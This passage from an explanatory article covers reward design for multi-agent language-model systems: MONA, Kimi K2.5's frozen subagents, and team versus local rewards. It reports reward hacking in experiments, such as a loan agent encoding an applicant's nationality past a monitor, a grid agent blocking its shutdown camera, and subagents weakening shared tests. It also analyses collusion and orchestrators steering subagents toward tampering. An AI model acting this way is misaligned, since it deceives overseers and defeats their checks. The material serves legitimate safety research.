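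This result is harder to interpret because the ordinary agent also concealed nationality in a run where the researchers had mistakenly rewarded it for mentioning nationality. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The monitor therefore probably didn't cause the concealment, but the reward from the final decision still gave the agent a reason to pass the information on.

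In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a simple grid. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, after which a camera would end the task. But the agent earned a point for every box, so it could score more by blocking the camera and pushing in others. Here the approval came from the expected reward of a separate policy that always behaved as intended.

Because the grid is simple, the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from one to fifty. At one step it behaved as intended, and beyond a certain horizon it began to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could optimise further ahead before it started doing so. Random errors in the approval made the agent less competent at short horizons, but there was a fairly wide range of horizons where it still did the task properly. Lindner told Filan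 that the errors did less harm than he had expected, though he thought a systematic bias in the approval could be worse.

The researchers also repeated the test with a small neural network. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates in the table from the researchers' released data. Perhaps the most useful result is that MONA trained a network that always cheated at the start to stop cheating, in about as many steps as it took to teach the proper behaviour from scratch. So MONA can remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep it from discovering one.

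| Experiment | Agent and runs | Measured reward | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 10 seeds per method | Higher with ordinary training | Higher with MONA |
| Loan applications | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 5 seeds per method | Ordinary training above the fair ceiling of 0.4, MONA close to it | Ordinary agent used nationality, MONA agent did not |
| Camera Dropbox | Small neural network, 10 trials per method | Higher with ordinary training | Intended behaviour in 7.7% of cases with ordinary training, 99.9% with MONA |

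Both methods in these experiments graded every step, so grading each part of the work separately was not enough to prevent cheating. Cheating depended on whether the grade for one step also reinforced the others. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes research that identified the summing of future step rewards as a primary cause of reward hacking. Using the lowest future reward instead of the sum substantially reduced the problem. A developer training a team of subagents can therefore grade every subtask carefully and still end up with a team reward by adding the grades together and giving every subagent the total.

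### When the approval depends on the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the approval in the loan task. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from the agent's summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Training still optimised only one step at a time, but the hacking came back. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the profitable decision, and the applicant's nationality again affected the result.

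The frozen model couldn't learn to coordinate with the agent, so the agent had learned to steer an ordinary reader. Something similar seems to happen early in ordinary training, when the agent's summaries worked almost as well on a frozen decision-maker as on the agent itself. Later, the agent became better than the frozen model at decoding its own hints, so the two steps had become coordinated. If a reward depends on what another instance does next, freezing that instance prevents this later coordination but leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate it.

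The overseer's approval can rest on pure opinion, a full view of the outcome, or something in between. The safest and most restrictive option Farquhar and colleagues list is for overseers to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. A looser option is to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, which is how they describe the approval in their main experiments. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real result and computes the approval from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

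A forecast can also lead an overseer to approve a reward hack before anyone has seen the result. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will score. Traders who notice the hidden nationality will predict a high score and may not say why, so the overseer approves the hack without knowing it exists. Filan noticed that this overseer, who can predict the reward but not how the agent will get it, is worse off than one who knows less. An overseer who can't predict the high reward won't approve the action because of it, and one who also sees how the agent will get the reward can reject the action. Lindner thought this partial knowledge unlikely when people imagine the consequences themselves, but accepted that a prediction market could produce it.

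Learned approval is the natural choice for large-scale training, but there is little evidence on how well it works. Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with simple trained classifiers. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few opportunities to cheat. The training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the original runs, and most used a single seed. The results are therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and they don't show whether an agent trained for longer would become competent or start cheating.

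### From time steps to roles

MONA can be applied to a team by replacing "later steps" with "other instances". The loan task hardly changes: one subagent summarises the application, and another reads the summary and decides. Ordinary training then corresponds to a reward that includes the other subagent's result, while MONA grades each subagent on its own part. Read this way, the two language-model experiments are small tests of a role-bounded reward, and the restriction prevented the hack in both. A single network also did both jobs. The experiments did not test the harder case, in which an orchestrator learns from the combined result at the same time.

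The central argument still holds after the change. Under a team reward, a subagent's action can affect its own reward through another instance's work, and a role-bounded reward removes that path. The subagent still has an incentive to influence its own grader, just as the MONA agent has one to influence its overseer.

Other parts of MONA take extra work to apply to subagents. In MONA, a step's approval can't depend on later steps if the overseer gives it before they happen. Subagents often run at the same time and share files, so there is no such boundary between them. If one subagent's grader looks at a system that includes another's output, the first subagent's reward can depend on that output. The developer can prevent this by grading each subagent's work against a saved copy of the system from before any of them started.

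A subtask can also be much bigger than a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, while keeping it well below the size at which an agent could do unacceptable damage in a single step. A role-bounded reward treats the whole subtask as one step. A grader may be able to check a subtask like correcting one function accurately, but running a company's network for a day involves enough steps to allow the multi-step hacks that a role-bounded reward doesn't address.

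A role-bounded reward also leaves room for trades like the swapped answers described earlier. Farquhar and colleagues tried to study this kind of cooperation in a game where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent earned the difference between its price limit and what it paid. Each had the higher limit in half of the auctions, so both could gain by taking turns to win at a very low price. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce this collusion and MONA, which let the agents learn from only one auction at a time, to prevent it. The ordinary agents tried various ways of colluding and earned more when they did, but they eventually went back to competing. The test was therefore inconclusive, because there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent. Still, each agent already had its own reward, so a role-bounded reward would not have removed the incentive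 to collude, whereas MONA's shorter horizon would have.

MONA could also preserve some useful cooperation. A grader can reward an action for its expected benefit to other instances, as long as the reward doesn't depend on whether that benefit occurs. In the earlier patch example, no mixing weight could encourage a warning without also encouraging tampering, but a grader that reviews the subagent's actions can reward the warning and penalise the tampering. This works only when the grader can recognise the value of the help and detect the tampering.

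### Scoring a subtask before the result is known

The orchestrator is an obvious choice to grade a subtask, since it wrote the assignment and receives the report. Most importantly, it should not have access to the final result when it gives the score, because that would make the subagent's reward depend on the team's outcome again.

If the orchestrator bases 80% of a subagent's score on the work itself and 20% on how the whole project turned out, it is using the mixing formula with λ = 0.2, even if the developer describes the score as local. Project outcomes can also affect the score without an explicit weighting. An orchestrator that sees a release succeed and then judges which subagents contributed most will tend to credit whatever made the release succeed. If that was a weakened test and the orchestrator hasn't noticed, training will reinforce the tampering. The frozen decision-maker in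 the loan task caused the same problem by turning a later result into an earlier score.

A project's final result can also influence training indirectly. A developer might train a local grader on past projects to predict which pieces of work lead to success. Farquhar and colleagues exclude methods that automatically score steps by their consequences, and the same rule should apply to subtasks. Or a developer might score each subtask on its own merits but train only on projects that succeeded. Training can then reinforce only actions from successful projects, so a subagent that saves a failing project by cheating gets its work into the training data.

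A less obvious risk arises when the orchestrator that grades the work also learns from the team result. After thousands of projects, it may become good at recognising work that leads to a high final score without understanding why it does, which is the situation that worried Filan. Scoring the work before the result is known would not solve this. A separate grader would be safer if it never trained on team results and saw only the assignment, the finished work and a saved copy of the rest of the system. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the protection remains when the orchestrator both learns and grades.

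### What MONA costs and when to use it

MONA does not prevent cheating that fits within one step. In the coding experiment, both kinds of agent sometimes wrote programs that recognised the expected tests instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. A subagent could cheat in the same way by fooling its local grader.

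The team also couldn't prove a general guarantee, and Lindner said they found no set of assumptions they were happy with that would give a firm result. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step looks good on its own, and then be close enough to the hack's reward to exploit it. Looking further ahead also doesn't always bring more reward. For example, suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second and ends with −91.

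MONA's main drawback is weaker performance, because it keeps an agent from learning any strategy its overseers can't understand, whether harmful or brilliant. The researchers' example is move 37 in game two of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be excellent. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought the loss might be smaller than this example suggests. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a strong player might have approved of it without being able to invent it. Filan proposed testing this by training a Go program on a good amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpassed that player. Lindner liked the idea and hopes more generally that MONA agents could perform well above human level, though below the best that ordinary training can achieve.

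Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train then-current systems with MONA. They thought developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm, and that better monitoring should come first. Lindner pointed out that standard chatbot training is already close to MONA, because it usually rewards one response at a time. The difference matters for agents that work for hours. A developer using MONA might judge an agent's approach after an hour, instead of waiting a day for the result as in ordinary training.

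The advice depended on a view of the risks in early 2025, when companies used agents in relatively low-stakes ways. That view is harder to hold after the Hugging Face incident, but the evidence for MONA has not grown nearly as fast as the risks. Lindner told Filan that he most wanted a realistic demonstration, and Heath's follow-up used only the original grid. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still say that MONA's key benefit is removing incentives for multi-step hacks. They present MONA as an alternative that their team has explored, while most of the team's work on overseeing stronger models now goes into debate between AI systems.

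Even in 2025, Farquhar and colleagues made an exception to their advice. They thought MONA might be necessary where a developer can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Subagents with access to shared tests or to other companies' systems could now be such a case.

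## Kimi K2.5: training the orchestrator while its subagents stay fixed

MONA is still a research method, but a commercial product already uses an even stricter restriction on subagents. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open model whose Agent Swarm feature can split a task among up to 100 subagents. Moonshot froze the subagents while it trained the orchestrator, and rewarded them neither for the team's result nor for their own subtasks.

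Moonshot's Kimi Team describes the method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), in its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The team freezes the subagents for two reasons, credit assignment and stability, neither of which is safety. Credit assignment is hard because a subagent can do bad work in a run that reaches the correct answer, or good work in one that doesn't, so the final result is a poor guide to what any one subagent did. On stability, Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the swarm to a football team that falls into chaos if all the players change tactics at once, so Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, which it likens to the coach.

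### What training changes

The orchestrator has one tool for creating subagents and another for giving them tasks. To create a subagent, it writes a system prompt that sets out the subagent's role, abilities and limits. Once given a task, the subagent works with its own record and returns a single message.

The subagents run on *checkpoints*, saved versions of a model from partway through its training. The Kimi Team began with small models as subagents to save computing power and later switched to larger ones.

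A subagent's message enters the orchestrator's record as an *observation*, like a page of search results. Training reinforces the orchestrator's choices in the better attempts but ignores the subagents' steps. If a subagent finds a crucial fact, training can reinforce the orchestrator's instruction to that subagent, but not how the subagent searched.

### The orchestrator's reward

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

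reward = w₁P + w₂F + R

R is the quality of the final result, as before. P rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and F is the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents finish. The Kimi Team calls the two weights λ₁ and λ₂, but they are unrelated to the mixing weight λ.

The team added P to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator defaults to working alone and never learns to delegate. But the orchestrator can hack P by launching many subagents without dividing the work meaningfully, which the team calls *spurious parallelism*. F makes this harder because the subagents also have to finish their assigned subtasks.

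An orchestrator that created many trivial subtasks would still score well on P and F. It therefore matters that the Kimi Team gradually lowers w₁ and w₂ to zero during training. By the end, the orchestrator's reward depends only on R.

The team also limits *critical steps*, which measure how long the user has to wait. For each stage of the work, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

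critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + largest number of steps by any subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which need 20, 35 and 50 steps. The stage counts as 51 critical steps, although the system takes 106 steps in total. Splitting the longest job into two 25-step jobs lowers the count to 36, but adding ten pointless subagents doesn't lower it.

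### Gains over a single agent

The Kimi Team compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three sets of tasks. BrowseComp tasks require finding facts that are hard to find on the web, and WideSearch tasks require gathering large collections of items. Moonshot built the third set itself, using jobs such as reading more than 100 documents.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm | Gain in points |
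|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | 6.3 |
| Moonshot's own tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% | 16.7 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast, with the largest speedups at the highest scores.

The BrowseComp figure overstates the benefit of teamwork. The single agent failed any task that exceeded its *context window*, the amount of text a model can handle at once. When the Kimi Team let it discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, which cuts the swarm's lead to 3.5 points. The lead was similar for the next model, whose swarm scored 86.3% against 83.2% for the single agent, according to Moonshot AI's April 2026 launch post, *Kimi K2.6*. The swarm can also do far more work in total. On BrowseComp, the K2.5 orchestrator could take 15 steps and each of its subagents could take 100.

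The gains show that a team of frozen subagents can be useful, but not how much performance is lost by freezing them. The Kimi Team reports no results for subagents trained alongside the orchestrator, which would be needed for that comparison.

Moonshot seems to have kept the method. K2.6 raised the maximum number of subagents from 100 to 300, and the product now runs on Kimi K3, released in July 2026. A newer help page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, still describes a trained orchestrator and frozen subagents. But the page may repeat older text, and the abstract of the new model's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), doesn't mention PARL.

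### Stricter than a role-bounded reward

Under a role-bounded reward, a subagent still learns from its own score, so it can learn to fool its local grader or trade answers. The team's result can also leak into that score.

Freezing the subagent removes all of these problems while the orchestrator is being trained. The subagent's weights don't change, so no reward can teach it anything, whether through λ, a careless grader or a trade. Training can't make it more obedient either, which was one of the risks of a local grader.

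A frozen subagent keeps whatever it learned earlier, including any habit of cheating. A checkpoint could have picked up such a habit in K2.5's general training, which included reinforcement learning on agentic tasks with rewards for correct outcomes.

Freezing a subagent also stops it from learning to behave better. In the earlier patch example, an accurate local grader scored the honest patch higher than the one that weakened the shared test. Training on those scores should make a subagent less willing to weaken the test, even when the orchestrator's instructions push it that way, but a frozen subagent stays as willing as it was at the start.

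### How fixed subagents can come to serve the final result

The orchestrator still learns from R, and R depends on what the subagents do. So training can change the subagents' behaviour by changing the instructions the orchestrator sends them.

Let x be the user's task, p an instruction the orchestrator might write, and o something a subagent might do in response. The probability that the system does o is

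P(o | x) = Σ π(p | x) · s(o | p)

where the sum runs over all possible instructions. Here π(p | x) is the orchestrator's probability of writing instruction p, and s(o | p) is the subagent's probability of responding with o. Freezing the subagent fixes s. But training changes π, giving more weight to the instructions that tend to produce a high R, and so it also changes how often the system does o.

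In the earlier patch example, with invented probabilities, the team scores 0.5 if the subagent leaves the shared test alone and 1.0 if it weakens the test.

| Orchestrator's instruction | Chance that the subagent weakens the test | Average team score |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the rounding error and don't edit the shared tests | 1% | 0.505 |
| Fix the rounding error | 5% | 0.525 |
| Get the whole test suite to pass | 40% | 0.700 |

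If the orchestrator starts out using the three instructions equally often, the subagent weakens the test about 15% of the time. Only the third instruction scores above the average of 0.577, so training makes the orchestrator use it more. Once the orchestrator uses it almost every time, the rate of weakened tests approaches 40%. The safest instruction has the lowest score, so training discourages its use most. The orchestrator doesn't have to intend any of this or know why the third instruction scores higher.

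In Google DeepMind's loan experiment, an agent learned to steer a frozen model in much this way, through the tone of its summaries. K2.5's orchestrator can influence its subagents more directly, because it writes their system prompts as well as their tasks. In one demonstration, K2.5 had to make a web page from 24 hours of video-game footage. The orchestrator created nine subagents to cut clips and wrote out the full video-editing command for one of them, leaving it almost nothing to decide.

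The orchestrator can also select among subagents' results. Suppose it gives the plain instruction in the table's second row to several subagents, each with its own copy of the program, and keeps the version that passes the most tests. Each subagent has a 5% chance of weakening the test. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, with eight subagents, and more than 99% with 100. The orchestrator then submits the tampered version because it scores best, so with 100 subagents the system usually submits tampered work, even though each subagent rarely tampers.

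*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that an orchestrator can improve results by choosing which agents act, without giving them new instructions. The system, Puppeteer, trains an orchestrator that only chooses which agent acts next. Its reward is the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for computation. In one version, every agent ran on the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a different way of reasoning or a different tool. Training the orchestrator raised the average score on four benchmarks from 0.51 to 0.61, and the score on a set of hard arithmetic problems from 0.25 to 0.48.

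With a mixed pool of small models, however, the average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and scores fell on two of the four benchmarks. So choosing agents well can help a lot, but not with every pool. These scores measure ordinary performance, and if the final grader had a flaw, the same training could just as easily favour the agents most likely to exploit it.

Dividing up the work creates another risk. An orchestrator could ask one subagent to update a test to match the program's current output, and another to make the program pass its tests. Each request is reasonable on its own, so a subagent that would refuse to rig a test might accept either. The Kimi Team keeps each subagent's view narrow so that the orchestrator's context window doesn't fill up, but this also makes it harder for a subagent to tell what its work is for.

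*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more precise way to train an orchestrator with frozen workers. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, plans the subtasks and assigns each one to a worker. To evaluate a decision, the training procedure returns to the point where the orchestrator made it, tries alternatives from there, and runs each one to the end. This reduces the credit problem that led Moonshot to freeze its subagents. Some of that problem remains even with frozen subagents, because the final result depends partly on luck and on the orchestrator's other decisions, so one success is weak evidence that any single instruction was good.

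The method beat the strongest competing systems by 0.7 to 3.8 points across seven benchmarks. But better credit assignment makes it easier for training to find an instruction that works by getting a worker to cheat. Liu and colleagues' performance reward gives a decision 0.50 if none of four continuations succeeds, 0.78 if one does and almost 1 if all four do. An instruction that produces a successful cheat only once in four tries would therefore get more than half of the possible increase in this reward. The full reward also includes terms for low cost and workable plans, but neither would penalise a low-cost cheat that follows a workable plan.

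| System | What the orchestrator controls | What its reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Subagents' system prompts, tasks and number | Final result, plus P and F early in training |
| Puppeteer | Which agent acts next | Final result and computing cost |
| E3-Orch | Intermediate goals, subtasks and choice of worker | Final result, cost and whether the plan is workable |

The orchestrator can draw out only behaviour that its subagents already produce under some instruction, and it can't develop a private code with them while they are frozen. Its instructions are also written down, so a developer can check them for signs of steering. Checking one agent's messages is easier than looking for learned habits in 100 subagents, though it might miss a harmful plan split into innocent requests. Restricting the orchestrator to a fixed set of prompts, as in Puppeteer, would limit its influence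 further but give up much of K2.5's flexibility.

No published result shows a Kimi orchestrator steering its subagents into cheating, and Moonshot doesn't report having looked for it. But an orchestrator with frozen subagents can already hack its reward through spurious parallelism, so the risk isn't purely theoretical.

### When the new checkpoint becomes the subagent

During training, the subagents ran on earlier checkpoints. In the Kimi Team's tests, however, they were "K2.5-based", so the newly trained model seems to have served as both orchestrator and subagent. If so, the subagents that users get run on weights already changed by training the orchestrator on the group's overall result.

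This is still different from rewarding subagents for the team's result. PARL reinforces delegating, reading reports and combining them into an answer that scores well, but never directly reinforces anything the model does as a subagent. Some of this training might carry over to the subagent's role. Having learned what makes a whole project score well, the model might guess what the orchestrator needs and go beyond its assignment to provide it. The K2.5 results don't show whether updates made in one role change behaviour in another, which is a general question about shared weights.

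The effect could also build up over several rounds of training. Suppose a developer trains an orchestrator with checkpoint 1 as the subagents, then uses the resulting checkpoint 2 as the subagents in the next round, and so on. The subagents learn nothing within a round, but each new generation inherits everything the previous orchestrator learned from the team's result. The Kimi Team doesn't say whether any of the checkpoints it used as subagents had already had orchestrator training.

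A developer could avoid this by keeping a separate model for the subagents and never giving it the orchestrator's updates. The developer would then have to maintain and improve two models, but the orchestrator might not need retraining every time the subagents change, because the one that Liu and colleagues trained also worked with sets of workers it hadn't been trained with. Moonshot AI is already moving towards mixed teams. It describes a preview feature, Claw Groups, in which K2.6 coordinates agents that users bring, running on any model. Moonshot's choice to freeze its own subagents can't guarantee anything about how other companies trained theirs.

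Researchers could find the source of a change in behaviour by pairing the old and new orchestrators with the old and new subagents in all four combinations, then counting how often each team tampers with a shared test. If tampering rises when only the orchestrator is new, its instructions or selections are responsible. If it rises when only the subagents are new, the training has changed how the model behaves as a subagent.

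*Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* says that Moonshot AI intends to let subagents communicate directly, which could make such tests harder to interpret. The subagents could then influence each other without going through the orchestrator, and a developer who read only the orchestrator's instructions would miss that influence.

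## Teams paid by the final result: what local rewards give up in performance

Kimi K2.5's results don't show how much performance a developer loses by keeping the team's result out of a subagent's reward. Several other developers include the team's result, and their experiments show that training agents together can bring large gains, but they mostly don't show whether the team reward caused those gains.

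### OpenAI Five and "team spirit"

The best-known example is older than language-model agents. OpenAI Five was a group of five agents that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions. Each agent controlled one hero, which earned points for things like collecting gold and lost points for dying. OpenAI then blended each hero's own score ρᵢ with the average score ρ̄ of all five:

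reward = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

OpenAI called the weight τ "team spirit". It works like λ in the earlier formula, except that the team's part of the reward is an average of individual scores instead of a separate grade for the final result.

OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 during training. It started low because a shared reward is noisy. At τ = 1, a hero that learns to fight better gets only a fifth of the benefit, mixed in with the effects of what its four teammates did, so a low τ gives it a much clearer signal about its own skills. But a hero rewarded only for its own score has little incentive to leave gold for a teammate who could use it better, so OpenAI's eventual aim was full team spirit (τ = 1).

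Averaging also makes sacrifice less attractive than it was in the patch example. Suppose a hero gives up a points so that its four teammates gain b points between them. Its own reward rises only when

τ > 5a / (b + 4a)

If the teammates gain five times what the hero loses, τ has to exceed 5/9, or about 0.56. In the patch example, the same five-to-one ratio required a λ of only 1/6, because every subagent received the team's whole gain rather than a fifth of it.

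OpenAI Five was a very strong team that finished its training on a fully shared reward. How much weaker it would have been otherwise is unknown, since OpenAI published no full-length run with τ fixed at 0. Even that run would not have tested a role-bounded reward, because every hero also got points when its team won. The schedule also raises a safety concern, because the agents learn basic skills under mostly individual rewards and then finish training under the reward that most encourages sacrifice.

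### Language-model teams that share a reward

The simplest way to reward a team of language models is to give every agent the same reward. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MAGRPO, which it tests on pairs of small models that write Python together. One agent writes a helper function, and the other writes a main function that can call it. In the basic version, neither sees the other's code. The joint reward depends on whether both functions exist, the code is valid and it passes tests, with a bonus if the main function makes real use of the helper. MAGRPO compares the reward for each joint attempt with the average for its group of attempts and applies the difference to both agents, without dividing the credit between them.

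On a set of problems that suit this division of labour, an untrained pair passed 40.1% of tests and a trained pair passed 71.2%. But the untrained pair was a weak baseline, since a single model of about the same total size passed 63.4% without extra training. With training, the single model passed 66.7%, 4.5 points below the trained pair. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the trained single model did better than the trained pair, passing 65.6% compared with 61.6%. A second turn with error messages raised the pair's scores to 75.0% on the first set and 68.4% on HumanEval.

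The gains in total reward are larger, from 54.3 to 86.0 on the first set, but much of that increase comes from the cooperation bonus. The agents learned to use each other's functions, which earned them reward but didn't always produce a better program than one model could write alone.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Together*, use a mixture. Their method, AT-GRPO, gives each agent

reward = α × team reward + local reward

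and they set α to 1 without tuning it. Dividing the formula by 1 + α turns it into the mixing formula with λ = α/(1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to λ = 1/2. In the patch example, that is three times the value at which weakening the shared test starts to pay.

To assign credit, AT-GRPO stops at one agent's turn and samples four possible responses from the same position. It scores them, compares the scores, and continues from the best response. In the published algorithm, a response gets credit only for the score on its own turn. An agent in AT-GRPO is therefore short-sighted over time but still rewarded for the team's performance, a combination that seemed hypothetical earlier.

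In their coding team, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. The team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is its own code's pass rate, which is nearly the same thing. The tester's local reward is the pass rate of a known correct solution on the tester's tests, so a test that checks almost nothing would earn the full local reward, much like the trivial tests in Google DeepMind's experiment. Only the team reward gives the tester a reason to write tests that expose bugs, and that reason may be weak because a good test mostly helps the coder on the next turn.

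Zhang's survey includes two more systems, both closer to the orchestrator-and-subagents design. M-GRPO scores a subagent partly on whether the main agent's final answer is right. It compares each agent only with others in the same role, so main agents and subagents have separate baselines. On web-research benchmarks, it beat both a trained single agent and a team in which only the main agent was trained. This suggests that freezing subagents lowers performance. But the subagents in the better team were both learning and rewarded partly for the final answer, so a team of subagents learning from local scores might have closed some or all of the gap.

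WideSeek-R1 trains a single 4-billion-parameter model to act as both a lead agent and its parallel subagents, and gives them all the same credit for the final answer. It scored 40.0% on WideSearch, about the same as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 working alone. This result is weak evidence about which reward the subagents needed, because it compares a trained team with a different, much larger single agent.

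### How much of the gain comes from training at all

Zhao and colleagues report scores for a single agent and for a team, each before and after training, so some of these effects can be separated. The table shows the success rates in per cent. The trained teams have a separate network for each role.

| Task and model size | Single agent, untrained | Single agent, trained | Team, untrained | Team, trained |
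|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-Path, 1.7 billion parameters | 5.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 97.0 |
| Plan-Path, 8 billion | 12.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 |
| Sokoban, 8 billion | 9.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 98.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, 8 billion | 22.8 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 33.1 |
| AIME 2024, 8 billion | 18.3 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 57.0 |
| OlympiadBench, 8 billion | 55.0 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 56.6 |

Plan-Path involves finding a route across a grid, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and the last two test mathematics.

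Much of the gap between an untrained single agent and a trained team can come from arranging the model into a team, before any training. On Plan-Path with the larger model, this accounted for 59 of the 84 points. On coding and mathematics, some of the gap also comes from extra attempts, since the team had up to four turns and the single agent had one. Training the team then added anywhere from 0.1 points on OlympiadBench to 87 on Plan-Path with the smaller model.

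In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the two Plan-Path agents separately and then put them together. The pair solved only 16% of the problems, while agents that trained together solved 96%. When the researchers swapped the two trained agents' roles, the score fell to 6%, so each agent had become highly specialised. The experiment compares separate training with joint training, so it doesn't directly measure the value of a team reward.

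But this experiment changed where the agents practised. An agent with a purely local reward can also practise inside the team, where it reads its partner's real messages and learns to work with them. The 80-point gap is therefore a good argument against training subagents in isolation, but it doesn't show which reward to use. Running the same team with α set to 0 would test that, and it requires changing only one number.

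### Direct comparisons of individual and shared rewards

*Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026), a workshop paper from the company Softmax, did make that kind of change, though with small game-playing networks instead of language models. It used SMACv2, a set of battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Five units, all controlled by the same network, fought five enemies. In one version, each unit's reward was proportional to the damage it had dealt. In the other, every unit received the team's average reward. The total reward was the same in both versions, and only its division among the units differed.

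The units with individual rewards won more often. The gap grew when the researchers made the battles harder by hiding each unit's type from it. The pattern was similar in Tribal Village, a larger game with 48 agents, where the individually rewarded agents collected more of the available reward but won exactly as often.

The other comparison comes from a student project at Stanford. Karabiyik (2026), in *When Does Specialist RL Help a Small-Model Multi-Agent Pipeline?*, trained a team of five small agents to answer questions about long documents. An orchestrator divides each question among three specialists (an extractor, a calculator and a reasoner), and a synthesizer writes the answer. On FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, Karabiyik trained the specialists and the synthesizer together, rewarding them for the final answer, once with credit calculated for each agent and once with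 shared credit.

| Comparison | Individual | Shared | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMACv2, units know their type | 48% of battles won (± 18) | 39% (± 7) | 3 training runs each |
| SMACv2, type hidden | 39% of battles won (± 2) | 24% (± 7) | 3 training runs each |
| Tribal Village | 73.8% of a scripted team's reward | 58.4% | One selected version of each |
| FinanceBench | 42% of answers correct | 38% | 50 questions |

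All of this evidence is weak. In the first row, the spread between training runs is so wide that the 9-point difference could easily be chance. The 15-point difference in the second row is more convincing, but it still depends on only three runs. On FinanceBench, a difference of 4 points amounts to two questions.

Both versions of joint training on FinanceBench learned from the final answer, so they don't cleanly test a local reward either. Karabiyik got the best result by training the extractor alone, with a reward for matching a much larger model's answers to the same subtasks. That raised accuracy from 46% to 56%, while both versions of joint training lowered it. But the extractor run trained one agent instead of several, so the reward was not the only difference. The same kind of local reward didn't help the calculator and slightly hurt the reasoner.

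Local rewards led to better performance, rather than worse, in every direct comparison so far. The tasks probably explain much of this. A team wins a battle mostly by dealing damage, and answers a question about a filing mostly by finding the right figure, so a subagent that improves its own score almost automatically helps the team. In tasks like these, it is reasonable to expect a role-bounded reward to reduce performance little or not at all. Nobody seems to have measured the loss in tasks whose parts depend heavily on each other, such as a large software project, and there are good reasons to expect one.

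### When better subtasks make a worse whole

Karabiyik's project shows that a subagent's reward can rise while the team's performance falls. On LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about patients' records, the extractor's average reward rose from 0.39 to 0.53 during training, but the team's accuracy fell from 66% to 57%.

The newly trained extractor's reports were better, but the synthesizer couldn't use them because it had learned to read the old extractor's reports, which looked different. After Karabiyik retrained the synthesizer on the new reports, accuracy recovered to 67%. With a much stronger model as both orchestrator and synthesizer, accuracy was 74% with the new extractor and 70% with the old one.

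A team reward would have penalised the extractor for becoming hard to read. But Karabiyik fixed the problem without one, by retraining the agent that received the extractor's work. A developer who uses local rewards can do the same, but would have to repeat the retraining each time a subagent changes. In this case, the retraining only returned the small team to its original performance.

Individual rewards can also lead agents to a worse outcome even when each agent responds perfectly to its own reward. The MAGRPO paper illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose A or B. The table shows one way of splitting the team's reward between them, with agent 1's share first.

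| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

The team does best when both agents choose A, for a total of 10. But either agent can then raise its own share from 5 to 6 by switching to B. Once one has switched, neither gains by changing again, and the team is left with 7. Under a shared reward, neither agent would gain by leaving the best outcome. Splitting the 7 differently would also fix the problem. If the agent that chose B received 4 and the other received 3, both would prefer to stay with A.

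Neither split is role-bounded, because each agent's share depends on what the other does. A role-bounded grader would give A and B fixed scores. If it scored A higher, both agents would choose A and the team would get 10, but if it scored B higher, both would choose B and the team would get nothing. A role-bounded reward therefore removes the incentive to exploit the other agent, but it makes the team's result depend entirely on whether the local grader gives the higher score to the choice that is better for the team.

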